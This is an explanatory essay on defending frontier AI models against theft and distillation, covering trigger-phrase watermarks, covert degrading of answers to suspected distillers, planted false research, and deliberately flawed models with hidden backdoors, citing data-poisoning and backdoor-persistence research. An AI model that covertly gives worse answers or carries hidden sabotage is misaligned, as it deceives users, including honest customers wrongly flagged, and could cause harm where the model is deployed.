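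**Marks** help a developer trace stolen material. If the developer makes two slightly different versions of each of ten documents, it can give each of 1,024 employees a different combination. But it has to see the leaked copies to identify the source. For models, Banerjee suggests training in a hidden response to a secret phrase. The developer could then enter the phrase into a suspect model to check whether it was the stolen one. This works if a rival sells access to the model, but not if a government uses it in secret.

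Developers can also give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. Banning them often achieves little. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Watching suspected customers can reveal more than banning them. According to Agnost AI, Anthropic found a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax before it had launched the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

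The September 2026 advisory recommends altering the answers given to suspects without telling them. Its suggestions include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers should still tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the advisory's accusations.

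The NSA, CISA and FBI also warn that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A distiller can check many mathematics and coding answers automatically and discard the wrong ones. A correct but shallow answer is more likely to pass these checks, and it still teaches the rival's model less. Mahmood mentions speculation that Anthropic's coding tool adds fake training data to answers for suspected distillers, but does not confirm it.

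Honest customers may get worse answers by mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 heavy users are distillers, and the developer's test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The test would flag 90 distillers and 198 honest customers. SecureWorld points out that, now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether the developer has downgraded their answers.

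### What false research has to achieve

False research is worth planting only if it convinces the rival, takes a long time to disprove, and doesn't mislead the developer's own staff.

The CIA knew what the KGB wanted because it had the KGB's list. A developer can learn something about what an intruder wants by watching what they search for. But deception is harder against a rival with more access. An intruder with broad access can check a false result against the code, the chat messages and later experiments. If the rival also has an insider, that person can ask a colleague about it.

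AI research is also relatively easy to test. A flawed turbine may run for months before it fails, but a rival can often try a new training technique on a small model within days and run a stolen model through standard tests in hours. A false claim that a technique works only at very large scale would take longer to disprove, since this is true of some real techniques. But a rival could train models of several sizes and check whether the gain grew as promised, without paying for a full training run.

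The developer's own staff are easier to mislead than the staff at Stoll's laboratory were, because thousands of people and AI agents may read the files planted for the intruder. An engineer could use a false recipe in a real training run. Planted documents could also end up in the training data, and Mahmood cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt a model with 13 billion parameters. A developer should keep false material out of working repositories and record every item somewhere the intruder can't reach. A small group should approve each item, as the Pentagon committee did for Cassidy.

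A deception may slow the rival even if the rival discovers it. Weiss argued that his plan would still succeed if someone exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it collected. A rival that suspects some stolen results are false has to repeat experiments it had hoped to skip. If doubt halved the boost that stolen secrets give to its learning rate, its lag would settle at about 5.8 months instead of 5.

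Doubt about a whole model could do a thief more harm, because standard tests may miss a hidden flaw. A government might hesitate to use a stolen model in a weapon or an intelligence system. Distillers face similar uncertainty. In a White House memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as countermeasures improve. A developer could create some of this doubt just by announcing that it uses decoys, without planting any false research.

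### When to stop watching

Watching an intruder pays only if

expected harm to the rival + intelligence gained > what leaks meanwhile

All three can be roughly estimated in lag-months. Using the earlier figures, each month of reading research saves the rival about 2.5 lag-months. The most useful intelligence is usually the location of the intruder's other routes in. The table extends the earlier example of an intruder with three routes, who stays another 8.7 months on average if an eviction fails. It assumes that each month after the first halves the chance that any given route has been missed.

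| Month of watching | Chance of finding all routes | Expected later access prevented | Lag-months prevented | Lag-months leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% to 73% | 4.5 months | 11 | 2.5 |
| Second | 73% to 86% | 1.1 months | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Third | 86% to 93% | 0.6 months | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Watching the intruder is clearly worthwhile for the first month, barely worthwhile for the second, and not worthwhile for the third. If the intruder could copy a new model during that time, the developer would lose about another 10.5 lag-months, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of even the first month. So the developer should make the weights inaccessible to the intruder before it starts watching, or evict the intruder immediately.

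False research adds little to the benefit. If the rival lost a whole month of progress, its lag would grow by one month and then slowly return to normal, adding 7 lag-months in total. But one false lead is unlikely to occupy all of the rival's researchers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival believes it, and that it would then take up a tenth of the rival's research effort for three months. The expected harm to the rival is 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 × 7, or about 0.6 lag-months, which offsets only a week of leaks. A developer might plant false material while it investigates, but it shouldn't delay an eviction to do so.

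Watching may be more useful when the intruder is an insider, because it could reveal the handler and other recruits. The developer can also move the person to less sensitive work to reduce what leaks. A government may want to watch for longer than the company does, since the government gains much of the intelligence while the company loses the secrets. Before the operation begins, the two should agree on an end date and on what would end it sooner.

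### Deliberately flawed models

A developer could also let an intruder steal a model with a hidden flaw, the closest AI equivalent of the CIA's turbines. Mahmood describes hidden behaviours in models as nearly impossible to detect and hard to remove, and cites research in which attempts to remove them only hid them better. The flaw might therefore survive the rival's checks, but the developer could not fix it or recall the stolen model.

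A rival that stole a sabotaged model could publish the weights, and American companies and hospitals could end up using them. The rival could also supply the model to another government. Mahmood states that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI built on stolen American technology. A flaw that made such a weapon fail might protect its targets or send the weapon into a crowd. The rival could also treat the sabotage as an attack and retaliate.

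The flawed model would also have to perform well, or the rival would reject it after a few hours of testing. The developer would be giving the rival a capable model in the hope that the flaw would eventually harm the rival more than the model helped it. A hidden mark that only identifies the model carries much less risk.
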